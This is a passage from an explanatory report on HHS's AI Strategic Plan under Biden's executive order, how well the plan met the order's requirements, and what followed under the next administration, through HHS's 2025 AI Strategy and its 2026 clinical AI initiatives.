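The other two chapters, on cybersecurity and internal operations, support the primary ones. Each primary chapter covers the organizations involved, what AI could do, current trends, and possible uses and their risks, then sets out an action plan. The action plans, including one for cybersecurity, take up about 70 pages.

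HHS organized the actions under four goals: encouraging innovation and adoption, promoting trustworthy development and responsible use, widening access to AI tools and data, and preparing workers to use them. It planned to pursue these goals through regulation, grants, guidance, public education and its own purchasing.

Two of the working groups Healthcare Dive listed, biosecurity and ethics, have no chapter of their own. HHS put the biosecurity material in the chapter on medical products. Ethics and responsibility became one of the four goals, so it appears in every primary chapter. Human services, which the order left out of its list of fields, has 24 pages of its own.

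HHS was cautious about regulation. It intended to work mainly through existing rules, clarify or add guidance where needed, and seek new powers "where appropriate". According to a disclaimer at the front, the plan "does not modify or interpret any requirements" under the main food, drug and public health laws and creates no rights or obligations for the public, so a patient denied coverage by an insurer's algorithm could not have used it to challenge the decision.

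### How well the plan fits the order's seven areas

The comparison below uses the plan's introduction and the table near the front in which HHS summarized its planned actions. "Planned" means that HHS listed the work as an action, "existing" means that HHS had already done the work, and "discussion" means that HHS stated a principle without a matching action.

| Area in the order | Where the plan covers it | What HHS offered |
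|---|---|---|
| (A) AI in care and payment | Health care delivery chapter | Planned: clearer processes for coverage and payment. Discussion: human oversight |
| (B) Safety and performance monitoring | Medical products chapter; goal on trustworthy AI | Planned: outside evaluation, monitoring, and regulation suited to AI that changes in use |
| (C) Equity | Goals on trustworthy AI and access | Planned: evidence on reducing risks to equity, and wider access to well-prepared data |
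| (D) Safety, privacy and security | Cybersecurity chapter; goal on trustworthy AI | Planned: evidence on reducing privacy and data security risks |
| (E) Documentation for local users | Introduction; goal on trustworthy AI | Existing: ONC's disclosure rule. Planned: more reporting on how tools work |
| (F) Work with state, local, Tribal and territorial agencies | Introduction; domain chapters | Existing: the public-benefits plan. Planned: resources and help building capacity |
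| (G) Workplace efficiency and satisfaction | Workforce goal; internal operations chapter | Planned: AI to ease staff shortages and burnout |

HHS planned some work in every area, so the plan meets the order's undemanding standard. But many of the commitments are vague. The summary often uses verbs such as "promoting" and "supporting", and it gives no dates or budgets. The chapter on medical research lists actions that HHS "could pursue", which are closer to proposals than commitments.

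The summary does not include two of the order's more specific requests: a way to tell regulators, developers and users about product updates (area B), and building security standards into software development (area D). HHS notes that the summary is not exhaustive and leaves the details to the chapters.

HHS made the Chief AI Officer responsible for leading the plan's implementation. The officer was also to oversee the department's AI governance structure, which included the AI Governance Board, and look for projects that divisions could share. The divisions kept most of the substantive work. For example, the FDA would develop risk-based oversight of AI medical products, and CMS would decide when to cover services that use AI.

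This list of roles does not include the task force. HHS thanked it in the acknowledgements and assigned the next stage to others, which suggests the department saw the task force's job as finished.

### The Secretary's other duties

Among the other duties, the public-benefits plan is the best documented. HHS released it on April 29, 2024, two days after the 180-day deadline, which fell on a Saturday. The plan offers guidance to state, local, Tribal and territorial governments on choosing, buying and managing AI for benefits programs. It also explains how OMB's categories of AI that affects people's rights or safety apply to those programs. Stanford HAI checked the document itself and judged that it met the requirement.

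HHS did more on nondiscrimination than the order required. The Secretary only had to consider taking action, but in April 2024 HHS finished its rule on discrimination by clinical algorithms, under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. HHS had proposed the rule more than a year before Biden signed the order, so the order deserves limited credit.

The evidence that HHS completed the quality strategy is weaker. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions 180 Days* (2024) describes a finished HHS strategy with "rigorous frameworks for AI testing and evaluation" and a list of future steps. Stanford HAI looked for other evidence but had found none by May 31, 2024. Its tracker lists the White House's statement under the task force's strategic plan, but the description fits the Secretary's quality strategy much better.

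The main evidence on the two duties due in October 2024 also comes from the White House, which said HHS had established an AI safety program to track harmful incidents in health care and evaluate ways to prevent them. Axios' *AI executive order hits 1 year mark* (2024) reported the same, but it quoted the White House fact sheet and may have relied on it. The White House did not say whether the program had written specifications for a central incident repository or developed recommendations for health care providers, both of which the order required.

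The White House announcement describes less drug-development work than the order required. The White House credited HHS with "objectives, goals, and high-level principles" for AI in drug development and AI-enabled devices. The order also required HHS to identify the new rules, legal powers, money and staff it would need. The announcement mentions none of these. HHS may have covered them in a document it did not release, but the announcement alone does not show that HHS did everything the order required.

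### Two orders from a new President

On January 20, 2025, Trump rescinded the order through Executive Order 14148, which revoked many of Biden's directives. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, directing officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Where the law allowed, they were to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with a new policy of sustaining American dominance in AI.

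The Congressional Research Service's December 2025 account of both orders and the Strategic Plan mentions no formal end to the task force and no decision to keep or withdraw the plan. The task force most likely just stopped meeting. It had lost its legal basis and finished its only assignment, and Robert F. Kennedy Jr. became Secretary on February 13, 2025.

The plan fell within the review that Trump had ordered, but HHS did not need to repeal it because it was not binding. The department could ignore it or reuse parts of it. HHS had issued its binding rules on disclosure and discrimination under powers from Congress, so they did not lapse when the order was rescinded, and changing them would take new rulemaking.

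In a February 2025 request for public comment, the National Science Foundation gave the new administration's case against the order, which was that its burdensome requirements had "hampered the private sector's ability to innovate". That is a reasonable objection to some parts of the order, such as the requirement that developers of the most powerful AI systems report safety test results to the government, but a weak one to the task force, which could not impose requirements on anyone.

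The administration made a better argument about health care in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. It said the sector was especially slow to adopt AI because of distrust, complex regulation and a lack of clear standards for governance and risk. It wanted a "try-first" culture, including test sites, created with the FDA's help, where companies could try AI tools quickly if they shared their results. Part of the task force's assignment had been to supply the missing standards, so the two administrations agreed on at least one obstacle.

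Biden's officials had argued that safeguards had to accompany adoption. In her letter opening the Strategic Plan, Palm wrote that the department's optimism about AI was "tempered with a deep sense of responsibility". The plan warns that inaccurate AI can harm patients or lead to them being denied care, and that biased AI can misjudge what people need. The Congressional Research Service describes the change of administration as a shift from reducing risk to rapid development and use. That is broadly right, though the first of the Strategic Plan's four goals was to encourage innovation and adoption.

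### The 2025 AI Strategy

HHS published its next department-wide AI document, the *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy*, on December 4, 2025, though its last page gives an issue date of September 30. It is 20 pages long, a tenth the length of the Strategic Plan. Deputy Secretary Jim O'Neill and Clark Minor, who was both Chief Information Officer and acting Chief AI Officer, issued it. They cited Executive Order 14179, the AI Action Plan and two OMB memos on how agencies use and buy AI.

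The strategy has five pillars:

1. Governance and risk management
2. Shared data, computing power and other infrastructure
3. Training and tools for HHS staff
4. Reproducible health research
5. Better health care and public health

The first three are mainly about HHS itself. O'Neill wrote that the department had made ChatGPT available to all its employees, and he expected AI to speed up drug approvals at the FDA, claims decisions at CMS and grant reviews. HHS counted 271 active or planned uses of AI in fiscal year 2024 and expected the total to grow by about 70 percent the next year, to roughly 460.

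Some of this was already under way. In June 2025 the FDA launched Elsa, a generative AI tool that helps its staff with tasks such as reviewing clinical trial protocols. That month CMS also announced a test of AI in prior authorization for selected services in six states. Prior authorization is the process of approving a treatment before Medicare pays for it. The test brought AI into original Medicare for the kind of coverage decision Public Citizen had complained about in Medicare Advantage.

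The strategy kept some of the earlier safeguards for HHS's own systems. For "high-impact" AI, which could significantly affect people's health or rights, HHS planned testing before use, independent review, continued monitoring and a safe way to shut down systems that do not comply. An AI Governance Board of senior leaders from the divisions was to meet at least twice a year. The strategy does not name the board's chair, so it is unclear whether the Deputy Secretary still led it, as Palm had in 2024.

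HHS also suggested ways to measure progress, such as staff time saved or deaths from sepsis avoided, but only as examples and without target numbers. The summary in the Strategic Plan includes no comparable measures. Equity, which had its own area in the order, is not among the new strategy's pillars or goals, although HHS promised civil rights protections in its AI contracts.

The 2025 AI Strategy does not cite the Strategic Plan, but it seems to draw on the older text. Both documents include a sentence that starts "While AI has existed in some form since the mid-20th century", and both say that HHS divisions have "many areas of complementary and interdependent responsibilities". The strategy also repeats a line on making data more usable for AI, with medical research changed to health care and human services. Some of the task force's wording therefore remained in use after the order was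 rescinded, even though HHS gave the new strategy a different purpose and legal basis.

### Clinical AI in 2026

The 2025 AI Strategy included relatively little about AI in hospitals and clinics. The month it came out, HHS asked the public how it could use regulation, payment and research funding to speed up the adoption of AI in clinical care. The department reviewed more than 7,000 comments, according to *HHS Vows to Prioritize Guidance, Coordination for AI Adoption in Clinical Care* (Bennet, 2026).

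HHS officials presented their response at an online event on June 25, 2026. In the transcript, HHS's *Accelerating the Adoption of Clinical AI* (2026), Arman Sharma of the Secretary's office sets out three priorities:

- **Coordination:** HHS divisions should give consistent answers and make it clear whom to approach.
- **Adoption support:** Clinics and hospitals need practical help with fitting AI into their work and governing its use.
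- **Evaluation and benchmarking:** Patients and clinicians need a way to tell whether an AI tool is good.

Olsen (2026), in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*, reported the same three requests from the health care sector. They are close to what Biden's order had asked for: a department-wide plan from the task force, documentation to help local users under area (E), and a quality strategy from the Secretary that covered the evaluation of AI tools. The sector was still asking for this help more than two and a half years after the order was issued. That is weak evidence against the Strategic Plan, since the administration that wrote it had only ten days to carry it out.

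At the event, officials justified faster adoption largely by the cost and quality of care. Mark Atalla, a deputy at ONC, said national health spending had reached $5.3 trillion in 2024 and that spending per person had grown by more than 7 percent a year in 2023 and 2024. He hoped AI would bring costs down. To show what AI could already do, he cited a study in which an AI-led coaching program for people with prediabetes did no worse than a human-led one.

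The most ambitious project at the event came from ARPA-H, the HHS agency that funds high-risk health research. Its ADVOCATE program supports teams building an AI agent that could make diagnoses and prescribe or change medications for patients with heart failure. Earlier HHS examples were mostly office software and decision aids. Other teams will build a system to help people supervise such agents, and participating health systems will test the technology in randomized trials.

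Rick Abramson, who directs the FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence, said the agency wanted clearer rules that were proportionate to risk and covered tools before and after they reached the market. He gave no details because the FDA was still developing its policy. Both aims would have fitted easily into the Strategic Plan.

Responsibility for AI at HHS is now spread among several officials. Thomas Keane, the National Coordinator, heads ONC, which coordinates clinical AI work. The Chief AI Officer has reported to the Chief Information Officer since the March 2026 reorganization. By late July, Clark Minor had left as Chief Information Officer and David Hong was filling the post temporarily, according to *David Hong Named Acting CIO at HHS After Clark Minor Exit* (Jamison, 2026). Minor had also been acting Chief AI Officer when the 2025 AI Strategy came out, so his departure may have left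 that job open too.

At the end of June, Trump nominated Chris Klomp, the director of Medicare, as HHS Deputy Secretary (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Nominates Chris Klomp as HHS Deputy Secretary*). In September, the FDA named Jared Seehafer its first deputy commissioner for technology and AI (Edwards, 2026, *Jared Seehafer Named FDA Deputy Commissioner for Tech & AI*). Clinical AI was by then a top strategic priority at CMS, though clinicians were still debating its risks, according to Landi (2026, *At CTA event, federal health officials outline AI ambitions*).

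HHS has also continued to expand its own use of AI. In October 2026, it planned to give the AI company Anthropic a contract without competitive bidding so that staff could keep using Anthropic's Claude models after a $1 government-wide deal expired (Bruce, 2026, *HHS plans no-bid enterprise AI deal with Anthropic*). The following month, Robles (2026) reported in *HHS tests AI in FOIA processing, launches 'radical transparency' website* that the department was testing AI on public requests for government records, hoping to answer them more efficiently.
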